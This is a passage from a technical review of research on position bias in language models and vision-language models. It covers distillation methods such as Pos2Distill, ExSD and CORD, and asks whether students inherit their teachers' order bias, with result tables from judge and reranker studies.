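A student can also be order-invariant by construction and learn only the task from its teacher. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* applies this approach to three vision-language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each student starts as a copy of its teacher but processes the options separately, as in tree attention. The teacher answers each of 1,591 training questions once, in the original order, so the student learns from fixed-order targets.

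Changing the structure without training lowered average accuracy in five of six tests with reordered text options. Distillation then recovered 2.2 to 4.4 points in those five tests. The trained students' average accuracy differed from the original models' by −2.0 to +1.7 points, while the share of questions they answered correctly under every order was 5.0 to 18.9 points higher. The study trained no students on averaged targets, so it can't show whether the teacher's fixed order lowered their accuracy.

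## Distillation from other targets with less position bias

A teacher can also give less biased answers without seeing the same question in many orders. If researchers know which part of a prompt contains the answer, they can put that part in the position the teacher handles best, or show the teacher only that part. Two recent methods do this for prompts made of many documents. Another method leaves the teacher's bias in place and gives the student a structure that can't use the order.

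Finding an answer in a set of documents differs from choosing among options. The model typically gets a question and 20 documents, one of which contains the answer (the *answer document*). It replies in its own words, so it can't be biased toward an option letter, and the documents are evidence rather than possible answers. Position bias appears as lower accuracy when the answer document is in certain positions. Many models are most accurate when it comes first or last, a pattern known as *lost in the middle*.

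Studies of this task put the answer document in several positions and report the mean accuracy and the accuracy at the worst position. This *worst-position accuracy* is a much easier standard than worst-order accuracy. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly at each of five positions has a worst-position accuracy of 60%, even if it gets different questions right at each one.

### Learning from the best position

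*Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduced Pos2Distill, which trains a model on its own answers from the position where it performs best. In one example, a model asked to name the first orca in captivity answered Wanda when the document containing the answer was in any of the first four places and Moby Doll when it was in any of the other sixteen. The answers began with the same words and diverged at the name, a pattern the researchers found to be typical. When they corrected the first wrong token by hand, the model could usually continue correctly.

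For questions with the answer in a single document, the method works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, reads the documents with the answer document first and writes an answer.
2. The student reads them with the answer document in another place. For each token of the teacher's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
3. Places where the student differs most from the teacher get more weight.
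4. A further penalty, called anchoring, keeps the student close to the teacher when the answer document comes first.

The table shows what each part contributed for Qwen1.5-7B. It lists percent accuracy for each position of the answer document, on questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| Training | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
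| Teacher's text only | 61.7 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 60.2 |
| Teacher's probabilities | 61.7 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 | 65.1 |
| With weighting | 64.5 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 66.7 |
| With weighting and anchoring | 69.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

Training on the teacher's text alone made accuracy more even across positions, mainly by lowering the highest accuracy. Soft labels made the largest difference, probably because they show how close the alternatives were at the few tokens where the answers diverge. With the full method, accuracy at the first position was still 3.7 points below the untrained model's.

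On WebQuestions, another set of search queries, Llama-3-8B averaged 56.7% after training, compared with 57.9% when the answer document was in the best position. The paper describes the 56.7% as an average across 20 positions, but its table lists five tested positions among 20 documents.

Like any teacher that is always given one fixed order, this one produces targets that don't reward the student for depending on position. However, the student also learns the errors that the teacher makes at the position where it performs best.

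A second version handles questions that require two documents. The teacher sees both documents at the end of the list, where it does best, and the student learns from the teacher's written reasoning. Depending on where the two documents were, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 26.8% to 38.4% before training and from 46.5% to 51.3% afterwards. The student's worst result is well above the teacher's best, so it must have learned more than how to make up for a bad position. Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format, since the test requires an exact match after a set phrase.

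### Learning from the answer document alone

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, remove the other documents from the teacher's prompt. In their method, *Exchangeable Self-Distillation* (ExSD), the model first answers each question with only the answer document in its prompt. A small adapter then learns to give the same answer when the prompt also contains 19 wrong documents in random order, with the answer document at a random position among them.

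Two propositions explain the shuffling. They describe an ideal reader, one that has reached the lowest possible loss on its training data. Such a reader weighs each document by the probability that it contains the answer. If the wrong documents are independent of one another, the weight of the document x at place j is

$$r_j\;\propto\;\pi(j)\,\frac{F_1(x_j)}{F_{0,j}(x_j)}$$

Here π(j) is how often the answer document was at position j in training. F₁ is the probability that an answer document looks like x, and F₀,ⱼ is the probability that a wrong document at position j looks like x.

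The first proposition says that an ideal reader ignores order if the answer document is equally likely to be anywhere and the wrong documents are shuffled. Both π and F₀ are then the same at every place, so only the content of a document affects its weight. (The full proof doesn't need the wrong documents to be independent.)

According to the second proposition, a document's position is evidence of whether it contains the answer when wrong documents differ systematically by position. Suppose a prompt has two documents, and a document with the answer closely matches the question 80% of the time. A wrong document closely matches it 40% of the time in first place and 10% in second place. If both documents match closely, the likelihood ratios are 0.8/0.4 = 2 for the first and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for the second, so an ideal reader gives the second document 80% of the weight. If the documents had been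 shuffled in the training data, each would get 50%.

Search engines create this pattern because they list the closest matches first. A model trained on documents in search order should therefore learn to discount the early ones. Ma and colleagues tested this by training Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, on several arrangements of the same documents. Training on search order shifted its accuracy towards the end of the list, and placing the answer document only in the second half shifted it further. Training on the reverse order shifted accuracy back towards the start.

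Both propositions apply wherever the training answers come from, whether they are the model's own or correct answers supplied by people. They therefore justify the shuffling but not the distillation.

### When the order carries information

Ignoring the order of documents makes answers worse if the order is useful. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *CORD* with Phi-3, a model with about 3 billion parameters. They penalized differences between the model's outputs when the documents were in search order and in random order. On MS MARCO, where a large search system had ranked the documents, the penalty lowered the overlap with reference answers from 41.3 to 36.9 out of 100. On a dataset with many irrelevant documents and no meaningful ranking, the penalty raised the score from 56.5 to 57.9.

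CORD keeps the penalty but limits the shuffling. For each question, it prepares one version with all the documents shuffled and another with only the lower-ranked ones shuffled. It uses the version under which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. CORD scored 44.7 on MS MARCO and 58.7 on the other dataset. Training on correct answers in both the original and altered orders, without the penalty, already reached 44.5 on MS MARCO, so almost all the improvement there came from the extra training examples. The penalty helped more on HotpotQA, where questions require several documents. The share of exactly correct answers there rose from 58.6% to 63.6%.

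ExSD doesn't seem to lose much when the documents have a useful order. When Ma and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B documents in the order a search system returned them, ExSD training raised its accuracy by 4.0 to 5.5 points. Accuracy didn't fall significantly on questions where the document containing the answer ranked first.

### How much comes from shuffling and how much from distillation

Ma and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B in several ways with the same adapter size and almost the same number of training steps. They used another language model to judge the answers, because checking only whether a reply contains the correct words favors long replies. The table shows accuracy in percent on 452 questions with 20 documents. The middle column shows the average for the fifth, tenth and fifteenth places.

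| Training | First | Middle | Last | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 52.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 51.3 |
| Correct answers, search order | 53.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 63.4 | 53.3 |
| Correct answers, shuffled | 62.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| ExSD | 58.4 | 64.7 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 58.4 |
| ExSD, unfiltered | 60.4 | 63.7 | 71.5 | 64.6 | 60.4 |
| CORD, reimplemented | 52.9 | 66.5 | 69.7 | 64.4 | 52.9 |
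| Pos2Distill, reimplemented | 60.4 | 54.3 | 63.7 | 57.4 | 52.7 |

ExSD raised the mean from 56.6% to 65.3% and the worst position from 51.3% to 58.4%, but little of this gain came from distillation. Ordinary training on correct answers, with the documents in search order, raised the mean by 6.8 points. Shuffling the documents added only 1.2 points to the mean but 8.9 to the worst position. Replacing the correct answers with the model's own then raised the mean by 0.7 points and lowered the worst position by 3.8, though neither change was statistically significant. A separate test on 735 questions gave a similar result. ExSD had a mean of 60.7% and a worst position of 55.1%, compared with 58.6% and 55.8% for training on correct answers.

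Practice on the task produced most of Vicuna's gain in mean accuracy, but most of the gain at the worst position came from shuffling. Shuffling also mattered when the model trained on its own answers. In the separate test, training in search order lowered accuracy at the first position by 4.1 points with the model's own answers and 4.9 points with correct ones, compared with the untrained model.

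Distillation contributed more for Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives its mean and worst-position accuracy with 10, 20 and 30 documents.

| Training | Mean, 10 | Mean, 20 | Mean, 30 | Worst, 10 | Worst, 20 | Worst, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 58.8 | 53.8 |
| Correct answers, shuffled | 70.7 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 67.5 | 64.2 | 61.7 |
| ExSD, unfiltered | 71.7 | 70.2 | 67.7 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 65.3 |
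| ExSD | 74.0 | 70.9 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 69.5 | 68.8 |

With 20 documents, the mean rose 9.4 points, of which 5.6 came from shuffled training on correct answers and 3.8 from the model's own answers. At the worst position, the two contributed about equally.

The default version of ExSD also uses correct answers, but only to discard questions the teacher answered incorrectly. This filter removed about a quarter of the questions. Without the filter, ExSD's advantage over training on correct answers was smaller for Qwen and statistically clear for the mean only with 20 documents.

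The difference between the models is probably due to the style of the correct answers, which are often just two words long. Ma and colleagues suggest that such answers are further from Qwen's usual style than from Vicuna's. Training on the correct answers also affected other tasks. On LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, Qwen's average score fell by 4.4 points after this training and by 1.5 after ExSD. Its answers about scientific papers shrank from 7.0 words to 2.2 after training on correct answers, but were 7.2 words long after ExSD. Preserving the model's behavior may therefore be a better reason to train it on its own answers than any further reduction in position bias.

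The poor result for Pos2Distill should be treated with caution, because Ma and colleagues didn't use the original training setup. They trained an adapter for one pass through the data and showed each question with the answer document in one new place, whereas Wang and colleagues used four places and two passes. Using four places on a quarter of the questions hardly changed the result, with a mean accuracy of 57.2% and 53.3% at the worst position. The targets were good enough for a larger gain, since Vicuna before distillation was right 62.8% of the time with the answer document first. Wang and colleagues reported gains of 6.3 points for Mistral 7B and 7.2 for Qwen1.5-7B, so the method may depend heavily on the model or the training settings.

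The comparison with CORD is also less one-sided than the worst-position figures suggest. The two methods had nearly the same mean. The reimplemented CORD is weak at the first position, as the second proposition predicts, because it always keeps one prompt in search order. CORD was designed for rankings that carry information, while this test puts the answer document in every position equally often.

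ExSD didn't make Vicuna's accuracy even across positions, either. Accuracy rose from 58.4% at the first position to 73.9% at the last, and the standard deviation across positions stayed at 5.4 points. Ma and colleagues traced this rise to the model's position numbers, which weaken the influence of distant text. Reducing the distances between tokens in the documents by a quarter raised accuracy at the first position to 67.7% and cut the standard deviation to 1.7 points, but it also made the model drop characters when copying long codes. Training on shuffled data can teach a model that position is uninformative, but the model's structure may still make text at some positions harder to read.

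### Removing position from the student's structure

The student in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* is unaffected by option order even before distillation, because the options share position numbers and can't attend to one another, as in tree attention. The teacher receives the options only in their original order, and distillation is meant to restore the accuracy lost through the structural change.

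The study tested three models on two datasets for each of four kinds of reordering: text options, images, worked examples, and swapping an image with its question. The table shows percentage accuracy after each step. The first two columns average the six tests with reordered text options, and the last two average all 24 tests.

| Model | Text options, average | Text options, every order correct | All tests, average | All tests, every order correct |
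|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Shared positions, untrained | 63.0 | 61.8 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
| Shared positions, distilled | 66.0 | 65.2 | 66.2 | 65.6 |

On text options, the new structure lowered average accuracy by 3.0 points, and distillation recovered almost exactly that amount. Across all tests, the share of questions answered correctly under every order rose by 12.3 points. The structure contributed 9.2 of those points. Distillation contributed the other 3.1, largely by making the model more accurate in general.

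The ablation does not test distillation without the new structure. In the study's setup, that student would start as a copy of the teacher and see the same prompts, so its loss would be zero from the first step and it would learn nothing. A more useful control would train a student with the ordinary structure on the same targets but show it the options in shuffled orders.

The study compared distillation with training on correct answers under the new structure. Distillation gave higher average accuracy for all three models, by 1.9 to 3.6 points. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the targets, because training on correct answers updated all of the language model's weights, while distillation changed only a small adapter.

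Items can share positions and still attend to one another. When the items were an image and a question, blocking attention between them lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy on one dataset from 79.3% to 56.5%. A symmetrical version, in which each item can attend to the other, reached 79.9% without any training. In principle, the same design would let answer options attend to one another without their order affecting the result. The study didn't test it on text options, so it is unclear whether it would help with questions that require comparing them closely.

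### From documents to answer options

The targets that work for documents don't transfer easily to multiple choice. To apply Pos2Distill to options, a researcher would have to place the correct option where the model does best. In the radiator question from the introduction, that means putting heat at A, where Phi-3-mini chooses it only because the model favors A. The target would be right because the researcher had supplied the answer, so the method would amount to training on correct answers with soft labels.

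ExSD has a similar difficulty, since a teacher that sees only the correct option has nothing to choose between. A closer equivalent would be to let the teacher answer before it sees the options, as Hanna and Feng did with GPT-4.1 mini to reduce its flips. These answers could serve as training targets, although a teacher can't answer some questions without the options, such as which of four statements is false.

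The two propositions still apply, because they depend only on how the training data is arranged. If the correct option is equally likely to be in any position and the wrong options are shuffled, position doesn't help an ideal model predict the answer. But a dataset that lists the most tempting wrong options first would train a model to discount early options, even if the correct answers were spread evenly.

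In practice, training can fall well short of this ideal. Liu and colleagues' baseline decision model remained sensitive to order even though the correct options were spread evenly across positions in its training data, and reshuffling the options on each pass through the data helped only a little. Shuffling was far more effective in the document experiments, but the accuracy at the worst position there can't show whether individual answers became stable.

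There is also no direct evidence that training on shuffled documents makes a model less sensitive to the order of options. Vicuna's accuracy on MMLU was 49.8% before ExSD and 49.5% after, and the model chose the same letter as before on 90.7% of the questions. Ma and colleagues used MMLU to check that the model had kept its general abilities, and didn't report how often its answers changed when the options were reordered.

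## Whether students copy the bias of an uncorrected teacher

Developers often ask a teacher model each question once and train a student on the answers without correcting them for option order. If the teacher favors the first option, the student might learn to favor it too. The earlier derivation showed that an ideal student would copy the bias exactly if it always saw the options in the same order as its teacher. Real students learn imperfectly and start with biases of their own, so only experiments can show how much of the teacher's bias they copy.

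Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, construct a case in which a student that directly matches its teacher stays a fixed distance from the best possible student of the same kind, even with unlimited training data. This happens although the teacher is better than any such student could be. More data alone therefore may not remove a bias in the training targets. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, and it concerns teacher bias in general rather than option order.

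### What would show that a student copied its teacher

A student may already have the same bias as its teacher before training, so good evidence that it copied the bias requires at least three measurements of the student: before training, after training on the biased teacher, and after training on a corrected teacher. The two training runs should use the same questions, option orders and number of steps.

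The invented figures below show why all three are necessary. Each number is a student's lean towards the first option, in percentage points.

| Source of the student's bias | Before training | After the biased teacher | After the corrected teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the teacher | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Present from the start | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Produced by the training data | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Partly copied | 15 | 9 | 3 |

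After learning from the biased teacher, the student leans 9 points towards the first option in every row, so testing only that student would not distinguish the four cases. In the last row, 6 of those 9 points came from the teacher, even though training reduced the student's overall bias. Comparing the student before and after training would therefore wrongly suggest that the teacher added no bias.

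Researchers should also measure the teacher's bias on the same task, because a model can lean towards different positions on different tasks.

The studies of judges, rerankers and DeepSeek models described below each lack at least one of these measurements. The document-ranking experiment by Frohmann and colleagues comes closer. Training on one-order scores made the student's rankings steadier, and training on averaged scores made them steadier still, which suggests that the one-order scores passed on some order dependence. But averaging also makes the scores less noisy, which could account for part of the difference. Instability also has no direction, so it can't show whether the student favored the same positions as its teacher.

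### Judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, trained versions of Vicuna to judge pairs of answers. These students learned to reproduce GPT-4's scores and explanations for pairs of answers to 100,000 questions. In the basic training setup, they saw each pair in the same order as GPT-4 had, so a student that imitated GPT-4 perfectly would have copied its bias.

The researchers then gave each judge 5,000 new questions with the answers in both orders. The table shows how often a verdict changed in favor of whichever answer came first, and how often in favor of whichever came second. The lean is the first rate minus the second, in percentage points, so a positive number means the judge favored the first answer.

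| Judge | Training questions | Favored first | Favored second | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (teacher) | – | 6.1% | 8.1% | −2.0 |
| 7B student | 3,500 | 19.8% | 6.7% | +13.1 |
| 7B student, swapped copies added | 3,500 | 15.3% | 5.8% | +9.6 |
| 7B student | 100,000 | 12.3% | 5.1% | +7.2 |
| 33B student | 3,500 | 9.3% | 5.5% | +3.8 |
| 33B student | 100,000 | 6.9% | 5.2% | +1.6 |

The students leaned towards the first answer while their teacher, GPT-4, leaned slightly towards the second, which is strong evidence against simple copying. Measuring GPT-4 on the same pairs was essential because in the MT-Bench study it mostly favored the first answer when swapping the answers changed its verdict. Anyone relying on that result might have concluded that the students had inherited their lean.

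The effect of more data also suggests that the students didn't copy the teacher's bias. Training on 100,000 questions instead of 3,500 nearly halved the 7B student's lean, although all the extra verdicts came from the same uncorrected teacher. Larger students also leaned less. Both patterns make sense if the lean came from the student and faded as it learned to judge content. The students' leans did move towards GPT-4's, but only because they favored the first answer less often. They didn't favor the second answer more often, as they would have if they had picked up GPT-4's slight preference for it.

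The 7B student trained on 3,500 questions changed 26.6% of its verdicts when the answers swapped order, compared with 14.2% for GPT-4. That difference alone does not rule out copying, since a weaker judge has more close calls. Better evidence against copying is that the student favored the opposite position from GPT-4.

Zhu and colleagues reduced the bias by adding copies of the training pairs with the answers and their GPT-4 scores swapped, which lowered the share of verdicts that changed in favor of the first answer from 19.8% to 15.3%. The additional examples can't explain the whole improvement, because the swapped copies at most doubled the 3,500 examples, and ordinary training on 10,000 questions lowered the share only to 17.3%. If every pair had a swapped copy, the training verdicts favored each position equally often, so an imbalance in them can't have caused the remaining lean of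 9.6 points.

Changing only the prompt had a larger effect than swapping. The 7B student learned to judge without a reference answer, and its lean doubled from 13.1 to 26.6 points when the test prompt included one. Without a reference, a 33B student trained with all of the paper's improvements leaned 2.5 points towards the first answer. It leaned 5.0 points towards the second when the reference was hidden in a 400-word paragraph. The direction of a student's bias can therefore change without further training.

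The 7B student's lean fell from 13.1 to 4.5 points when it wrote its explanation before the scores. However, 25.6% of its verdicts still changed with the order, barely fewer than before. The changes were more evenly divided between the two positions, much as prior correction evened out the unstable answers in multiple-choice tests.

The study doesn't meet the full standard because it lacks both a measurement of Vicuna's bias before training and a student trained on verdicts averaged over both orders. The measurement would have been hard to obtain because the untrained Vicuna-13B failed to give a usable pair of scores on 77% of the questions. The students could still have copied GPT-4's order-dependent verdicts on individual pairs, which a measure of overall lean would not reveal. Checking whether the students and teacher reversed their verdicts on the same pairs would test for this.

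### Rerankers trained on GPT rankings

Several small rerankers learned from RankGPT, a method that prompts GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to rank up to 20 numbered passages at a time. The teacher returns the numbers in order of relevance, and the student learns to write the same sequence. In *Scaling Down, LiTting Up*, Tamber, Pradeep and Lin (2023) trained students of 220 million to 3 billion parameters this way. All of them ranked passages better than GPT-4 on two test sets and worse on two others. A student that beats its teacher could still have learned some of its position bias, even though it isn't simply reproducing the teacher's rankings.

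*LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares three 7-billion-parameter rerankers trained on GPT-4's rankings to test how much such students depend on the input order. RankZephyr's training included randomly shuffled lists. The reranker called First had no protection against position bias. DebiasFirst, the researchers' own method, starts from the same training data as First but shuffles and rotates each list so that passages appear in many positions. It also gives more weight to moves the model rarely makes from one position to another.

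The table gives nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over ten collections. The passages were either in the order a search system returned them or in random order.

| Reranker | Search order | Random order | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankZephyr | 51.1 | 49.8 | 1.3 |
| First | 51.6 | 49.8 | 1.8 |
| DebiasFirst | 52.4 | 52.0 | 0.4 |

In another test, the researchers moved a relevant passage through all 20 places in the list. RankZephyr and First ranked it less well when it came later, while DebiasFirst's results stayed nearly level. A small drawback was that DebiasFirst did worse than RankZephyr when the passage was in one of the first three places.

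Shuffling removes the search system's order, which is useful information for any reranker, so bias doesn't account for all of the drop in score. But DebiasFirst also had the highest average score when the list was in search order, so its weaker dependence on position didn't reduce overall quality.

Qiao and colleagues propose causes for the bias that don't require a biased teacher. The two main ones are the models' structure, which tends to give distant text less attention and the earliest text too much, and the training data, in which relevant passages are usually near the top because a search system put them there. They also note that when a reranker leaves passages out of its answer, programs usually add them at the end in their original order, which preserves part of that order.

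GPT-4's own bias remains a possible cause, because the study didn't measure it. Permutation self-consistency improved GPT-4's rankings in the 2023 tests, which suggests that they depended on input order.

DebiasFirst succeeded with GPT-4's uncorrected rankings, but it also shuffled the lists its student trained on, so its success doesn't show whether students copy a teacher's bias. Shuffling stops position from predicting relevance and separates the order the student sees from the order that influenced GPT-4. Either effect could have reduced the student's bias. The same uncertainty applies to RankVicuna, a student of GPT-3.5 that also trained on shuffled lists and didn't benefit from permutation self-consistency in two of the 2023 tests.

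Training four students would separate the two causes. Each cell in the table shows which of them could still bias the student.

| Teacher's rankings | Training lists in search order | Training lists in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Made once, in the order the student sees | Uneven placement and teacher bias | Teacher bias only |
| Averaged over many orders | Uneven placement only | Neither |

If the student trained on one-order rankings were more biased than the other student in the right-hand column, the difference would estimate how much bias it had learned from its teacher. If the two were equally biased, copying would not explain their bias.

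### DeepSeek models and the last option

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared three DeepSeek models as judges of paired responses. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before answering, while DeepSeek-V3 does not. The third is a 70-billion-parameter student, made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on text from R1. Using pairs from four human-preference datasets, the researchers put the better response first and then second. The table gives accuracy in percent for the two positions.

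| Judge | Emerton | Orca | Py | Truthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 → 93 | 59 → 91 | 61 → 93 | 59 → 79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 → 85 | 71 → 82 | 76 → 79 | 73 → 78 |
| R1's 70B student | 61 → 72 | 73 → 68 | 81 → 86 | 62 → 71 |

V3 and R1 favored the last response in all four sets, and the student did so in three. Llama 3.3 roughly represents the student before it was trained on R1's text. On Emerton, Llama was right 90% of the time with the better response first and 65% with it last, a 25-point lean towards the first response. The student leaned 11 points towards the last response, which R1 also favored. This is the best sign of copying in the study. But on Orca, Llama leaned 3 points towards the first response and the student leaned 5, so the student moved slightly away from R1.

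Unlike JudgeLM, this comparison includes a measurement before training. It does not include a version of Llama trained on outputs from a corrected R1 or from a different reasoning model, so several other explanations remain possible.

Learning to reason could itself create a preference for the last response. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models treat earlier text as intermediate steps and later text as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the responses, and the models chose the later response more often. If they are right, Llama might have developed the same preference after learning from any teacher that reasons at length. But V3 had the strongest preference for the last response even without such reasoning, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

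Wang and colleagues also suggest that the DeepSeek models share training data. R1 and V3 have the same base model, which could also explain why those two agree. These explanations fit the student's lean less well, because the student started from Llama and its main link to the other two is R1's text. It's unclear how many comparisons of two responses that text contained. If there were few, the student could have learned a general habit from R1, such as giving more weight to whatever it read last, but it is unlikely to have copied specific verdicts.

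The student's smaller differences between positions, of 5 to 11 points, may be partly noise. All the models sampled their answers with some randomness, and the researchers averaged three runs. The student's accuracy on Py with the unchanged prompt ranged from 64% to 83% across the paper's four experiments, a wider spread than those differences. V3's differences of 20 to 54 points are much harder to attribute to chance.

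The direction of the bias also changed with the task. On chemistry questions with ten options, V3 was right 57% of the time with the correct option first and 37% with it last. R1 scored 92% and 91%. A student's training data would therefore favor the first option if it came from V3's chemistry answers, and the last if it came from V3's verdicts about pairs.

### Controlled tests of other biases

Researchers have run better-controlled experiments on biases that don't involve position. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, studied *dataset shortcuts*, features that predict the right label in the training data but not in general. For example, an image model might recognize waterbirds by the water behind them. The researchers compared ordinary training with several methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts. For each method, they trained a large teacher,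 a smaller student that learned from the teacher's outputs, and a model of the student's size without a teacher.

Cheng and colleagues measured reliance on shortcuts by the *spurious gap*, which is accuracy on ordinary test data minus accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails. Students generally had larger gaps than their teachers, by an average of 12.7 points. They conclude that a student may amplify its teacher's remaining bias.

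The spurious gaps of models trained without a teacher differed from those of the distilled students by only 2.2 points on average, so most of the difference between teachers and students probably came from size. The distilled students had somewhat larger gaps than the models without a teacher because they did better on ordinary data but hardly any better where the shortcut failed. A student with this pattern has failed to learn something from its teacher rather than copied a bias.

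These averages are approximate. Teachers and students differed by 5.1 points on ordinary data and 7.3 on the harder examples, so under the paper's definition, their spurious gaps shouldn't differ by more than 12.4 points, the sum of those differences. The design also doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's bias, because teacher and student trained with the same method, and no student learned in the same way from both a biased and a corrected teacher.

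The study's most useful lesson for research on option order is that a distilled student needs to be compared with a model of the same size trained without a teacher. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the weaknesses of a small model for inherited bias. The study also found that better training data for both models reduced the difference between their spurious gaps from 12.7 to 8.2 points, more than either of two changes to the distillation procedure did. Using a larger teacher didn't reliably make the student less biased. For multiple-choice questions, the closest equivalent to the better training data is to spread the correct options evenly across positions and shuffle the others.

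Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, come closest to the full standard of proof, but they study a different bias, a judge's tendency to overrate its teacher's responses. They trained Mistral 7B on different teachers' judgments of the same pairs of responses. They then tested it on pairs where GPT-4 had written the worse response because it was told to be misleading, incomplete or off topic. A judge with low accuracy on this test is overrating GPT-4's responses.

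| Judgments used to train Mistral 7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| GPT-4 | 18.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% |
| GPT-4, corrected with GPT-3.5 | 39.1% |
| GPT-4, corrected with Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% |

Mistral overrated GPT-4's responses even before training, and training on GPT-4's judgments lowered its accuracy by another 14.0 points. Training on GPT-3.5's judgments of the same pairs lowered it by 5.3 points. Some of the increase in bias may therefore come from the training pairs or from preferences the two teachers share, but the other 8.7 points depend on the choice of teacher. This is good evidence that a student can acquire a teacher's preference.

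Training on GPT-4's judgments raised Mistral's accuracy as a judge on MT-Bench from 57.1% to 70.0% while its bias grew, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the increase in bias.

The researchers also kept only the training pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same winner, so that the two sets of judgments differed only in their written explanations. The student of GPT-4 still scored 18.0%, and the student of GPT-3.5 scored 23.0%. On a second training set, the difference was 7.3 points when the verdicts were identical and 6.1 points without this restriction. The explanations must therefore have passed on much of the bias. In its explanations, GPT-4 often praised features typical of its own writing, such as detail and depth, and its student learned to favor them even in off-topic responses.

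The evidence about the corrected teacher is weaker. The researchers used a second model to remove doubtful verdicts and to rewrite GPT-4's explanations with more attention to serious flaws. This changed the number and content of the training examples as well as the bias. The result also depended heavily on the threshold for removing verdicts. With GPT-3.5 as the second model, a medium threshold gave 39.1%, a looser one 27.7%, and a stricter one 23.9%.

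A student could learn position bias from explanations in a similar way. If a teacher picks the first option because of its position and then writes a reason based on its content, the student may learn to write content-based reasons for whichever option comes first. Correcting only the chosen letters might then leave some of the bias in the training data.

Position bias should nevertheless be easier to prevent than a preference for GPT-4's style, because shuffling the student's options independently of the teacher's breaks the link between position and verdict. Shuffling can't weaken the link between GPT-4's style and a favorable verdict, since a response keeps its style in any position. The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that students can learn a systematic preference from a few thousand examples, but we can't use its numbers to predict how much position bias they would learn.

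### Separating copied bias from the student's own

Training can also cause position bias without a teacher. For example, Vicuna became less accurate at the first position after training on correct answers with the documents in search order.

For pairwise judging, a developer could estimate how much of a student's position bias is copied from its teacher by reversing the order that the teacher sees. The developer would train two copies of the same student on the same pairs in the same orders. The teacher would judge each pair in the student's order for one copy and in the reverse order for the other, and a program would map the reversed verdicts back to the answer texts. If the teacher favors the first answer it sees, its labels for the other copy would then favor the answer that the student sees second.

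Bias from the student or the arrangement of the pairs should be about the same in both copies, while bias learned from the teacher should run in opposite directions.

Suppose the first copy leans 13 points towards the first answer and the second copy leans 5. If the two sources of bias add, the student's own lean is the midpoint, 9 points, and the teacher adds 4 points in the first copy and subtracts 4 in the second. Training a third copy on the average of the two verdicts would test this estimate, because that copy should lean by about 9 points.

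The experiment takes one extra teacher pass per pair, and its result would help a developer choose a remedy. In this example, a debiased teacher would remove only 4 of the 13 points. Balanced training data or a consistency penalty could also reduce the other 9, because both act on the student directly. This may be one reason Frohmann and colleagues' consistency penalty produced steadier rankings than averaged targets.
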